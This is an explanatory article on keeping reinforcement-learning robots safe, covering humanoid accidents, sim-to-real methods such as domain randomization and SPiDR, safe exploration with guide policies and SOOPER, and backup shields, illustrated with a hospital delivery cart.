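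After a road accident in China, the traffic police issue a document that divides responsibility between the parties. Luo Sikai, a lawyer quoted by 胡, said there is usually no trusted third party to do this when a robot injures someone, so victims have to go to court. He added that insurers have almost no past claims to base prices on, and that manufacturers may be unwilling to share their data. Operators need no licence, and one of them said a quick learner can pick up the controls in an hour or two.

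These accidents do not show that reinforcement learning makes humanoids dangerous, because no findings have established that it controlled the movements. Nor do they show that the software was sound and the operators were careless, since the claim of "misoperation" comes from an interested party. Nobody can say whether domain randomization or a better simulator would have prevented any of the injuries, but a solid barrier would probably have prevented most of them.

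*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, while fewer dealt with standards.

Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 want robots to be assessed for safety before they are used in shopping centres, parks and schools, and want operators to report accidents. Beijing is piloting a scheme in one development zone that requires commercial robot shows to have approval, a safety officer on site and an electronic fence to keep the robot inside its area. Such a fence might have stopped the robot in Chengdu before it reached the crowd, unless the fault was in its position tracking. It would have helped less in Linyi, because the robot was still on its stage and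 the boy had crossed the line.

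## Does training in many simulated worlds make a policy safe in the real one?

A hospital delivery cart works among people without a barrier to protect them, so their safety depends more on its policy. Engineers cannot simulate the hospital exactly, so they usually train the policy in thousands of slightly different simulated worlds. This can make the robot much better at its task, but it does not reliably keep it within a set limit on unsafe behavior. SPiDR, a method that As and colleagues developed, adds a penalty to help keep robots within that limit. It has worked on two real robots, but its guarantee depends on a quantity that nobody can calculate without knowing the real dynamics.

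### Varying the simulator and measuring the robot

To use domain randomization on the cart, engineers list the properties they are unsure about, such as floor friction, load, motor strength and delay. They choose a range for each, perhaps 0.2 to 0.6 for friction and 10 to 40 kilograms for the load. Before every simulated run, the program draws one value from each range to define a simulated world. The policy runs in thousands of these worlds, usually without receiving the values as input, and training raises its average reward across them. A policy that brakes just in time at a friction of 0.6 will hit obstacles in most of the other worlds, so training favours one that brakes earlier. If the robot has cameras, engineers can vary textures, lighting and viewpoints in the same way.

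Varying everything as widely as possible can destabilise training, as Da and colleagues point out. One solution is automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI used for its Rubik's Cube hand. It starts with narrow ranges of variation and widens them as the policy improves.

In *system identification*, engineers record how the real robot moves in response to known commands, then adjust the simulator's parameters until the simulated robot moves the same way. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) describes a walking robot whose simulated version gradually fell over with default motor parameters, although the real one walked. After the researchers fitted those parameters, the simulated robot walked much like the real one.

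Fitting can only find the best parameter values for the equations already in the simulator. If the simulator treats a soft object as rigid, no choice of mass or friction will make the object bend. For such cases, Aljalbout and colleagues describe a *residual model*, a network that learns the difference between simulated and real motion and corrects the simulator's output.

Both methods became standard partly because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Domain randomization needs no measurements, and it suits simulators that run thousands of copies of a robot at once, since each copy can have different parameters. But guessed ranges may miss the real values, or may be so wide that the policy becomes overcautious. Engineers can use measurements to centre the ranges, and randomization to cover what they could not measure precisely. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) describes a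 four-legged robot from 2018 for which randomizing the dynamics was not enough. The researchers first had to improve the motor model, and then randomized only what remained uncertain. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) likewise recommends building a more accurate simulator first, because narrower ranges then suffice and the policy can be less cautious.

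In the last stage of Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe, engineers test the policy in the real environment, then adjust the simulator and retrain. If the first policy is unsafe, they may not discover this until those tests.

### Safe on average, unsafe on every wet floor

Suppose that 90% of the cart's simulated worlds have dry floors, where its expected cost is 2, and 10% have wet floors, where its expected cost is 30. Its average cost is

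$$0.9\times 2+0.1\times 30=4.8$$

If the cost limit is 5, the policy meets it, although its expected cost on every wet floor is six times the limit.

How much this matters depends on why the worlds differ. If the cart works in one hospital where the floor is wet on 10% of runs, its expected cost is 4.8, even though most of the harm happens on those runs. But engineers often randomize friction because they do not know what floor the cart will meet. The hospital that buys the cart may mop its corridors all day, in which case the expected cost is 30.

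Adding more wet floors to training helps but doesn't solve the problem. If 20% of the worlds were wet, the same policy would have an average cost of 7.6, which is over the limit of 5, so training would have to change it. But training could stop at a policy with a cost of 2 on dry floors and 17 on wet ones, which averages exactly 5. Even if half the worlds were wet, a policy with a cost of 2 on dry floors could have a cost of 8 on wet ones and still meet the limit on average.

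The real world may also differ from the simulator in ways that no range of simulator parameters covers. In a simulated test, As and colleagues trained a race car with its throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in steps until it ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The car broke its cost limit in the test environment every time. The test simulator included the forces between tyres and ground. Changing the throttle parameter could not reproduce a skidding tyre in training because the training simulator used a simple model of the car that left those forces out.

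Correcting large mismatches of this kind may require real data. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), researchers collected a limited batch of movements from a real two-legged robot, used the data to train a model of the robot's dynamics, and then used that model to adapt the policy to physical changes beyond the randomized range. The data came from policies already running on the robot, so this approach can't make the first real run safe.

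### Training for the worst world

Robust constrained training replaces the average with the worst case. Engineers choose a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P}C_P(\pi)\le d$$

Here J_P and C_P are the policy's expected total reward and cost under dynamics P, and d is the cost limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an equivalent definition that allows several constraints, each of which the policy must satisfy under the worst dynamics in the set. The cart's policy would fail under this definition because its cost of 30 on wet floors counts in full, however rare wet floors are.

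Training in many simulated worlds makes a policy more cautious. If the cart starts to brake 0.4 metres before an obstacle, it can stop in time from about 2.2 metres per second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, but only from about 1.25 where the coefficient is 0.2. A policy that cannot tell the floors apart has to keep to the lower speed everywhere. Han and Feng's method could estimate friction from recent movements, which would let the cart speed up on a dry floor, but the cart would still have to slow down before any patch that might be wet.

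Training for the worst world also takes more computation, because that world may change whenever the policy does, and the algorithm has to keep searching for it. The world with the highest safety cost may differ from the one with the lowest reward. For the cart, a wet floor might cause the most collisions and a heavy load the slowest deliveries. According to As and colleagues, methods of this kind usually require engineers to make substantial changes to their training software.

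Researchers have tried approximations that need less computation since at least 2017. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* describes EPOpt, which trains on the worst-scoring share of an ensemble of simulators, and robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second agent learns to push the robot off balance. As and colleagues tested a more recent robust method, RAMU, on a real four-legged robot. It followed its commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. This result is weak evidence about robust training in general, because RAMU had trained in a single simulated world with its default settings. As and colleagues suggest that it might do better with domain randomization.

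A worst-case method covers only the worlds in its set. In an example from As and colleagues with a bold and a cautious action, every simulator underestimated the danger by one percentage point. Training for the worst of those simulators would still have led to the bold action, which broke the limit in reality.

### Turning a prediction error into extra cost

SPiDR stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It keeps the ordinary average over simulated worlds but charges the policy extra for entering situations where the simulators may be wrong. To calculate how large the charge must be, As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance:

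$$D_W(P,Q)=\inf_{\Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\Gamma}\big[\lVert x-y\rVert\big]$$

P and Q are two predictions of the next state. Γ is a way of pairing outcomes x from P with outcomes y from Q, and "inf" means the distance uses the pairing with the smallest average separation. Suppose the simulator predicts the cart will be at the 10-centimetre mark after one step, but in reality it is there 90% of the time and at the 14-centimetre mark 10% of the time. Turning one prediction into the other means moving a tenth of the probability by 4 centimetres, so the distance is 0.4 centimetres.

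Their Lemma 4.1 bounds the policy's real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(\hat p_{\xi},p^{*})(s,a)\big]$$

Each ξ is one setting of the randomized parameters, and C_ξ is the policy's expected cost in that simulated world. The simulated dynamics are p̂_ξ, and the real dynamics are p*. The last average is over the states s the policy visits and the actions a it takes in simulation, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states.

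One wrong prediction therefore changes the expected future cost by at most L times the distance. Such errors can occur at every step, and adding them up with discounting gives the factor γ/(1−γ). The simulation lemma has a second factor of 1/(1−γ). Here, L can contain that factor, because a small difference in position may decide whether the robot incurs costs for the rest of the run.

For example, if γ is 0.99, L is 1 per metre and the average distance is 1 centimetre, the second term is 0.99. A policy with a simulated cost of 4 is then sure to stay below a limit of 5, but one with a simulated cost of 4.9 might not.

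SPiDR in its ideal form adds the possible error to the cost of each step:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\xi}D_W(\hat p_{\xi},p^{*})(s,a)$$

If the policy's expected total of c̃ is at most d, its real expected cost is also at most d. The formula is stricter than the lemma requires, because summing the penalty over a whole run multiplies it by another 1/(1−γ). This makes no difference in practice, because engineers know neither L nor the real dynamics and must replace the whole penalty with an estimate.

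### Estimating the error from disagreement

The estimate comes from asking several simulators what happens next. From the same state and action, each of n randomized simulators produces a next state, and SPiDR adds up the variances of its components:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j},\ldots,s_{n,j})$$

Here s_{i,j} is component j of the next state in simulator i, such as a position or a speed. Suppose four simulators predict positions of 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1 centimetres for a slowly rolling cart. The variance is 0.005. For a cart that brakes hard in a turn, they predict 8, 10, 10 and 12 centimetres. The variance is then 2, which is 400 times as large. The penalty is λv, where λ is a number that engineers choose.

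The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of simulated worlds, as in ordinary domain randomization, and for each of them draw n extra simulators.
2. Let the policy choose an action in its own world, and record the reward and the cost.
3. Run the same action from the same state in the n extra simulators, and calculate v from their next states.
4. Add λv to the recorded cost, discard the extra next states, and continue the run in the policy's own world.
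5. Train the policy on these records with any algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes, using the original cost limit, and repeat.

The extra simulations add little training time. In three simulated tasks, eight extra simulators were enough to keep the policy within its safety limit, and using up to 32 made training only slightly longer. In a task where the policy had to balance a pole using camera images, training took about 33 minutes with SPiDR and 30 without.

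Penalizing disagreement between predictions differs from lowering the cost limit, because a lower limit requires the same caution everywhere. When As and colleagues trained policies for the real race car with lower limits of 7.5 and 0, the car's real cost fell but stayed too high. With the limit of 0, the training algorithm did not find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. SPiDR makes the policy more cautious mainly where predictions differ. In the pole-balancing task, for example, v was highest for strong pushes when the pole was nearly upright, where a small difference determines which way it falls.

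### Two real robots and six simulated tasks

The race car had to drive to a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of hitting an obstacle depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a hard hit had a higher cost than a gentle touch. The other robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. Each step on which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range had a cost of 1, since extreme leg positions can lead to falls or damage.

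| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| Domain randomization | Far over the limit | Far over the limit |
| SPiDR | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Effect of SPiDR on performance | Better, because the car overshot less | About the same |

Both robots remained useful despite this caution. The Go1 completed all its SPiDR trials without falling, and the car did better with SPiDR because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target. The walking result also held with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. But both safety measures were fairly narrow. The Go1's measure counted joint angles, so a policy within its limit could still walk into somebody. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car, and its obstacles stayed in fixed places, so the trials did not test whether it could detect something unexpected.

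The researchers also trained policies in one set of simulated worlds and tested them in another, using six tasks. In most tasks, the test worlds varied a property that had been fixed in training, such as the length of a pole. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six, while ordinary domain randomization did not. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from one standard benchmark, but only SPiDR met the limit on the simulated race car.

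The team could also check the penalty directly, because in these tests they could measure how much higher the cost was in the test worlds than in the training worlds. On average, the penalty exceeded that difference in all six tasks, but only barely for a simulated walking humanoid, where a slightly larger mismatch might have raised the cost by more than the penalty.

### When every simulator makes the same mistake

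The ideal penalty uses the real dynamics, while the practical one uses only simulators. As and colleagues connect the two with a second theorem. With high probability,

$$\max_{\xi}D_W(\hat p_{\xi},p^{*})(s,a)\ \le\ K_1\,v(s,a)+K_2\,\varepsilon+r_n$$

K₁ and K₂ do not depend on the state or action, and ε limits how far the real dynamics may differ from the simulators' combined prediction. The error from using only n simulators, r_n, shrinks as n grows, but the ε term does not. SPiDR penalizes only v, so the guarantee holds only if λ makes the penalty large enough to cover the other terms too.

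Suppose eight simulators give the cart different floor friction, but all assume its motors respond instantly. When the policy brakes on a straight, dry floor, the eight predictions nearly coincide, so v is close to zero. If the real motors respond late, the cart travels further than any simulator predicts. Adding more simulators with the same assumption does not help, and neither does multiplying the penalty by ten, because the result is still small. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the simulators' predictions always differ by at least some minimum amount.

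It also assumes that ε is finite, which excludes any real event that has zero probability in the simulators. If no simulated corridor contains people, a nurse stepping out of a doorway is such an event. SPiDR also assumes that costs and starting states are the same in simulation and reality, so it does not protect against a hospital with stricter rules or a harder starting position.

A shared error does not always make the method fail. The simulated race cars all lacked tyre forces, yet SPiDR stayed within the limit when the test simulator included them. A plausible explanation is that the simulators' predictions differed most in fast manoeuvres, which are also where tyres slip, so the penalty for disagreement discouraged the dangerous behaviour too. The cart's late motors might also do less harm if disagreement about friction had already made it slow down, but engineers cannot count on simulators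 disagreeing wherever a shared error is dangerous.

Simulators built in different ways should share fewer errors. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to copy 14 recorded human movements, then moved the policies between physics engines, the programs that calculate motion and contact. They had matched friction, motors and other settings across the engines as closely as they could. An attempt failed if the robot's body parts strayed, on average, more than half a metre from the reference movement.

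| Engine used for training | Success in IsaacGym | Success in IsaacSim | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

These large drops occurred between programs meant to simulate the same robot. Randomizing parameters within one engine leaves its contact calculations and other basic assumptions unchanged. For one of the movements, policies trained with domain randomization in a single engine succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, while a policy trained in the other three engines at once always succeeded. Across all 14 movements, the gain was smaller, with a success rate in MuJoCo of 56.4% after training in three engines and 50.0% after training in the best single engine.

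Lei and colleagues also prove that a mixture of simulators can have a smaller sim-to-real gap than any one of them. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than any individual simulator, and it uses the best mixture, which engineers could identify only if they knew the real dynamics. The assumption is reasonable if one simulator makes contacts too stiff and another too soft, but it fails for an error that all the simulators share. The team reports that its policies worked on a real Unitree G1, but it gives no failure rate and did not include a cost limit in the study.

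An ensemble drawn from several engines might improve SPiDR's penalty, because errors specific to one engine would then show up as disagreement. Neither team tested this combination.

### Setting the size of the penalty

Engineers must also choose λ. As and colleagues measured the typical size of v in simulation and picked values of λ that made the penalty about as large as the highest cost of a single step. They recommend then testing on the real robot, starting with the largest value and lowering it until the real cost is close to the limit. For the race car they tried 65, 60, 55 and 45. With 45, the car reached the target and stayed within its limit.

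The first real run is safe if the starting value of λ is large enough, but choosing that value requires some knowledge of how inaccurate the simulator is. Lowering λ until the real cost approaches the limit also uses up the safety margin. With only five trials per policy, a policy slightly over the limit could easily appear to be within it.

Tangri and Calliess compared SPiDR with other methods in November 2026, using three environments in which a second simulation stood in for reality. SPiDR stayed safe in all three but earned less reward than their own method. They had to tune its penalty parameter, λ, separately for each target environment, trying four or five values on three versions of each environment. They settled on 0.1 for a running robot and a navigation task, and 5 for crossing an icy lake, so a value that suits one task may be fifty times too large or too small for another.

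The starting rule was a poor guide to these choices. It gave 7 for the running robot, seventy times the chosen value. For the icy lake it gave 120. No policy could meet the penalized limit at that value, even in simulation, so training would only have reduced the cost and never optimized the reward.

Tangri and Calliess also point out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to a particular trained policy in a particular environment. They chose each λ partly by counting how often it led to an unsafe policy in the target environment. The target was simulated, so those failures harmed nobody. On a real robot, the same tuning could cause the accidents that zero-shot transfer is meant to avoid.

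## Can a robot learn a new task in the real world without accidents?

A robot can keep its average number of unsafe events below a limit while learning a new task in the real world if it starts with a cautious policy that is already safe there. None of the methods below guarantees zero accidents.

Robots may have to learn on site because their makers do not always know the task in advance. Suppose a hospital buys the delivery cart and then decides it should also collect meal trays from patients' rooms. The makers could not reward tray collection during training, but they knew that the cart must not hit beds or people. In Yang and colleagues' method, *guided safe exploration*, the robot learns about danger in the laboratory and learns the task later.

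### A guide for danger, a student for the task

In the laboratory, engineers train a policy called the *guide* on the cost signal, with no task reward. A policy trained only to avoid cost could stand still, so Yang and colleagues also reward the guide for the distance it moves at each step and for varying its actions. Without the distance reward, the guide was still safe but covered less ground, and policies that later learned from it needed more practice.

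When the hospital reveals the task, a second policy, the *student*, starts to learn it on the ward. Apart from a term that encourages varied actions, its reward at each step is

$$r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s)$$

Here r is the reward for the task, and π_guide(a | s) is the probability that the guide would choose the student's action a in state s. The student loses 0.69β if the guide would choose that action half the time, and 4.6β if the guide would choose it once in a hundred times. The weight β rises while the student is over the cost limit and falls once it is safe, so the student imitates the guide closely at first and later has more freedom to do what the task requires.

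An untrained student would still have many accidents before it learned to imitate, so the two policies share control. In the version that worked best, called *control-switch*, the student starts each run, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe event until the run ends. The student learns from the whole run, with a correction for the actions that the guide chose.

Control-switch limits the number of accidents in a run but does nothing to prevent the first one. A single accident may be acceptable if the cart scrapes a wall, but not if it knocks over a patient.

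### The theorem and the meal trays

The guide's safety in the hospital rests on Yang and colleagues' transfer theorem, which requires the same actions, equal expected costs and a target limit no stricter than the source limit. The proof uses a mapping, Ξ, which turns each hospital state into a laboratory state by dropping whatever the laboratory lacked, such as the direction of the goal. For every state s and action a,

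$$Q_{\text{target}}(s,a)=Q_{\text{source}}(\Xi(s),a)\le d_{\text{source}}\le d_{\text{target}}$$

Q is the expected total cost if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the guide from then on. For the equality to hold, the mapping may merge two hospital states only if their expected costs match under every policy.

Collecting trays could break each of these conditions:

- **Same actions.** The hospital bolts an arm onto the cart to lift the trays. The guide has no output for the arm, so when it takes over, it can steer the cart away from a bed but cannot pull in an arm that is sticking out across the corridor.
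- **Cost limit.** The hospital's limit is far stricter than the laboratory's. The guide might happen to meet it, but the theorem no longer implies that it does.
- **Equal expected cost.** The trays overhang the cart by 20 centimetres on each side. The laboratory cart never carried trays, so the mapping drops the load and treats a full cart like an empty one. A guide that passes beds with 15 centimetres to spare is safe when the cart is empty and hits the beds when it is full.

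The proof is also limited because it builds the source task out of the target task, by averaging the hospital's dynamics and costs over the states that the mapping merges. A simulator written before the hospital bought the cart would not derive its physics from the hospital in this way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if the costs or the robot's typical paths change, the source task may provide no useful information about safety. Zubia et al. (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address changed dynamics by making the agent robust in the controlled environment before the transfer.

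The theorem also covers only the guide, while control-switch mixes the guide with a student that may be unsafe. Suppose the limit is 5, γ is 0.99 and the student causes an event with a cost of 1 on its first step. The guide's expected cost from then on could be as high as 5, so the expected total could reach 1 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95. If the event happens at least 18 steps into the run, discounting brings this total under 5. Yang and colleagues say only that the guide can "basically ensure" the limit after an unsafe start.

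### Three simulated environments

Yang and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal and senses the objects around it. Each unsafe interaction had a cost of 1, and a run lasted up to 1,000 steps.

| Environment | Robot | Objects to avoid | What moves between runs | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | Neither the goal nor the hazard | 5 |
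| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | The goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | The goal and every object | 25 |

Each experiment was repeated with ten random seeds. Only guided exploration with control-switch and EGPO stayed safe throughout training in all three environments. EGPO relied on an expert policy already trained on the target task, which nobody would have if the task were unknown. Its learner also never became safe enough to work without the expert, while the student in guided exploration became safe enough to work without its guide. A version of guided exploration that reduced the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule was unsafe in the two harder environments.

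A simpler approach is to take a policy that is safe in the laboratory and continue training it on the new reward. The researchers tried this with two standard algorithms and let both policies observe the goal during the earlier training, which the guide could not do. Neither policy stayed safe throughout, and pre-training sometimes gave worse results than starting from scratch.

A robot that starts with a safe policy can still become unsafe, because training immediately begins to change the policy. After a few updates, the robot visits different states, and the laboratory results no longer describe its behavior. The researchers also suggest that a network trained to predict one reward has trouble adapting to another. Guided exploration avoids both problems by leaving the guide policy unchanged and training a new policy alongside it.

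These results are encouraging but narrow. The safety limits allowed an average of 5, 8 or 25 unsafe interactions per run, far more than a hospital would accept if each one were a collision. The experiments were run only in simulation, with the same physics in the source and target tasks, so they tested transfer to a new goal but not transfer from simulation to the real world.

### Force limits, safety critics and cautious planning

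Three earlier methods also carry information about danger from one task to another. The oldest limits how much harm a mistake can do. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, let a robot use only weak motor torques in a new environment and raise the limit as its behaviour improves. They assume that damage occurs only when the robot breaks a safety rule, and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit. The highest acceptable torque is then

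$$T_{\text{lim}}=\frac{D_{\text{safe}}}{p_u}$$

where D_safe is the permitted expected damage and p_u is the fraction of the time that the robot breaks the rule. If D_safe is 0.5, a robot that breaks the rule half the time may use 1 newton-metre, and one that breaks it a fifth of the time may use 2.5. Both a policy update and a higher torque limit could make the robot less safe, so the method adds a pessimistic allowance for each to the measured p_u before it sets the next limit.

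The team tested this on a real PR2, a two-armed robot that had to swirl a cup of almonds without spilling any. In just over eight minutes, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the method and 18.2 without torque limits. However, the joints had so much friction that the researchers had to start with a torque limit of 1.8 newton-metres, above the damage limit of 1.3. The method normally starts below the damage limit, so that even constant unsafe behaviour would be acceptable. Here the first attempts stayed within the damage limit only if the robot held the cup at an unsafe angle less than about 72% of the time.

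A torque limit would also be a poor choice for the delivery cart if its motors do the braking, because the cart would take longer to stop. Held and colleagues note that their approach also works with speed limits, which would suit a cart better.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, instead train a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the risk of failure from a given state and action. Its target is

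$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe}\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The critic learns in an environment where failures do no harm. While the robot learns its new task, it samples several possible actions and discards those with an estimated risk above a threshold. If every action is too risky, it takes the least risky one. The critic thus acts as a learned *shield*, a mechanism that blocks actions it predicts to be unsafe, and unlike control-switch it can intervene before the first accident.

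In one test, a simulated four-legged robot that had trained at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and about three times as often without the critic. The method's guarantee assumes that the critic is exactly right and that its earlier training covered every state and action in the new task. A critic trained around foam blocks has no experience of people, so its estimates are least reliable when the cart is around people, where accurate estimates matter most.

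*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL, a cautious planning method that trains several models of the dynamics across varied simulated worlds. In a new world, CARL uses these models to predict many possible outcomes of each plan, then subtracts a penalty from the plan's score for the predicted chance of a catastrophe. The models' predictions differ most in unfamiliar situations, and a plan scores worse even if only some of them predict danger. As the robot collects data, the models become more accurate and the robot needs less caution.

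Zhang and colleagues trained CARL on simulated cars of various widths, then tested it on one twice as wide as the widest. CARL was the only method to get the car round a corner, by driving slowly and taking a wide turn. But in a task where a moving cart balances a pole, CARL's cautious approach failed in nearly every attempt once the pole was almost twice as long as any in training.

### Falling back before the limit runs out

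A newer method keeps the fallback policy of guided exploration but switches to it earlier. SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, developed, pairs a conservative policy from a simulator with a policy that learns on the real robot. Before the robot takes an action that the learning policy proposes, SOOPER calculates

$$\Phi_t=\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t)$$

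The sum is the cost of the run so far. Q̄ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the conservative policy. If Φ_t is below the cost limit, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the conservative policy's action.

Suppose the limit is 5, the cart's cost so far is 2, and γ^t is 0.9. A fast turn with an estimated future cost of 4 brings the total to 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so the conservative policy takes over. A slower turn with an estimate of 3 brings it to 4.7, so the cart may try it. If the hospital lowered the limit to 4, the conservative policy would take over in both cases.

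The estimate comes from several neural networks that learn the robot's dynamics from its real-world runs. SOOPER adds to the cost wherever their predictions differ, much as SPiDR does with its simulators. The predictions differ less as data accumulate, so the learning policy can gradually act more freely.

Between real runs, the learning policy practises in the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A practice run ends when the conservative policy would take over, and the learning policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the conservative policy would have collected from there. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover when there is a safe route with a higher reward. It also receives a bonus for visiting places where the networks' predictions differ, because data from those places can show that more actions are safe.

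Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot meets its cost limit in every round of learning. They also prove that the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Some earlier methods explored before starting on the task, so they could guarantee a good final policy but not good performance during learning.

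The safety proof assumes, among other things, that the real dynamics lie within the range that the learned model allows. Before the robot has any real data, that range comes from the simulator plus an upper bound on its error, and engineers seldom have such a bound. As with SPiDR, the range may not cover people if the simulator left them out. The proof also assumes that dynamics and costs change gradually.

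A less obvious assumption is that the conservative policy's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's from every state, including states it would never have reached on its own. For example, a policy that has only driven the cart at walking pace might take over when the cart is heading for a bed at twice that speed. The policy would have avoided this situation by driving slowly, but that does not show it can prevent the collision.

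Even so, SOOPER has worked on a physical robot. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It received 60 commands a second, and both its motors and its position tracking had delays. SOOPER started with a policy from a simple simulator and continued to learn on the track. Over five repeats, it reached about twice the original policy's reward and stayed within its safety limit throughout. In a separate test on five simulated tasks with mismatched dynamics, SOOPER was the only one of four methods that stayed safe in every task.

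The race car experiment is better evidence than Safety Gym that a robot can learn safely despite a real mismatch, but its obstacles were tyres and its safety limit applied to an average. The neural networks also only approximate the model in the proof. Wendl and colleagues leave two problems to future work, which are setting limits on particular dangerous states and learning from one continuous stretch of experience. The second matters for a cart in a working hospital, which has to continue from wherever a mistake leaves it and can't return to its starting point after each attempt as the race car could.

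### Should a robot keep learning once it works?

Behdin and colleagues argue for learning after deployment only when an agent still receives a reliable reward signal and its surroundings are too complex for it to find the best policy in advance. This excludes, for example, a draughts program that has solved the game, because it has nothing left to learn.

Advocates of letting robots keep learning after deployment argue that the sim-to-real gap supports their approach. Domain randomization and system identification rely on engineers dealing with the gap before the robot starts work, but the robot continues to wear out afterwards. Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusted. As friction increased, a fixed policy eventually failed, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance. Engineers can retrain a fixed policy from time to time, but its performance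 declines until somebody notices.

The case for freezing a policy is that engineers can test it thoroughly, list the ways it fails and know that the policy in use is the one they tested. Held and colleagues warned in 2017 that a self-driving car or drone that learns as it goes could suddenly change its behaviour and hit a pedestrian. Frozen policies have also done well outside simulation, for example in steering high-altitude balloons. Behdin and colleagues attribute such successes to stable or easily simulated settings, or to deployments too short or too local for much to change.

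They reply that a fixed policy is not safer, because as the world changes the policy either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They are right that old test results lose their value when a hospital changes. But this also applies to a policy that keeps learning, and its own updates are a further source of change. Their argument shows that freezing the policy is not enough to keep a robot safe, but it does not show that continued learning would keep it safe.

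The reward signal is a bigger problem for the cart than for the software in their examples. Suppose the cart makes 100 runs a day and collides once in 10,000 runs. An update then saves ten seconds per run but triples the collision rate. After a week, the cart has 700 measurements of its faster deliveries, but there is an 81% chance that it has had no collisions. Learning from that week would favour the dangerous update. A separate limit on collisions would not help much, because the cart would have to estimate the collision rate from the same 700 runs. Counting near misses towards the limit would provide more frequent warnings, provided that near misses predict collisions.

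Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. They describe how Lyft tested its ride-matching system by alternating between policies in live service, and they quote its developers as saying that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". A hospital could not responsibly compare two carts this way, because the carts could hit patients during the test.

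Engineers also have options between freezing a policy and letting it change freely. A policy with fixed network weights can still adjust to a wet floor if it estimates friction from its recent movements, as Han and Feng's policy does. Tangri and Calliess propose running the real robot on a frozen policy while learning continues in simulation, and replacing that policy only when a new one passes a statistical test. This protects patients from untested updates but slows adaptation. If the cart's brakes began to wear, someone would have to slow the cart down or take it out of service until a new policy passed the test.

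## Can a backup controller protect people from an unsuitable policy?

A backup controller can protect people from many of a policy's mistakes if its own predictions are accurate and it takes over while a safe manoeuvre is still possible. It gives little protection when it relies on the same wrong assumption as the policy, which can easily happen if engineers develop both in the same simulator.

### What a shield checks

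A shield works between the policy and the motors. At each step, the policy proposes an action and the shield predicts the resulting state. If the robot could still recover from that state, the shield lets the action through. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe action. This may come from a backup policy, such as the guide in guided safe exploration, or it may be the proposed action changed only as much as needed to keep recovery possible.

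Suppose the delivery cart is heading for a parked bed at 2 metres per second. Its braking distance is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where v is the speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The cart needs about 0.34 metres on a dry floor with a coefficient of 0.6, and about 1.02 metres on a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2. A shield built for the dry floor would let the cart carry on until the bed was 0.34 metres away. On the wet floor, the cart would then hit the bed at about 1.6 metres per second with its brakes fully on. A policy trained on the dry floor fails in the same way, so this shield adds nothing.

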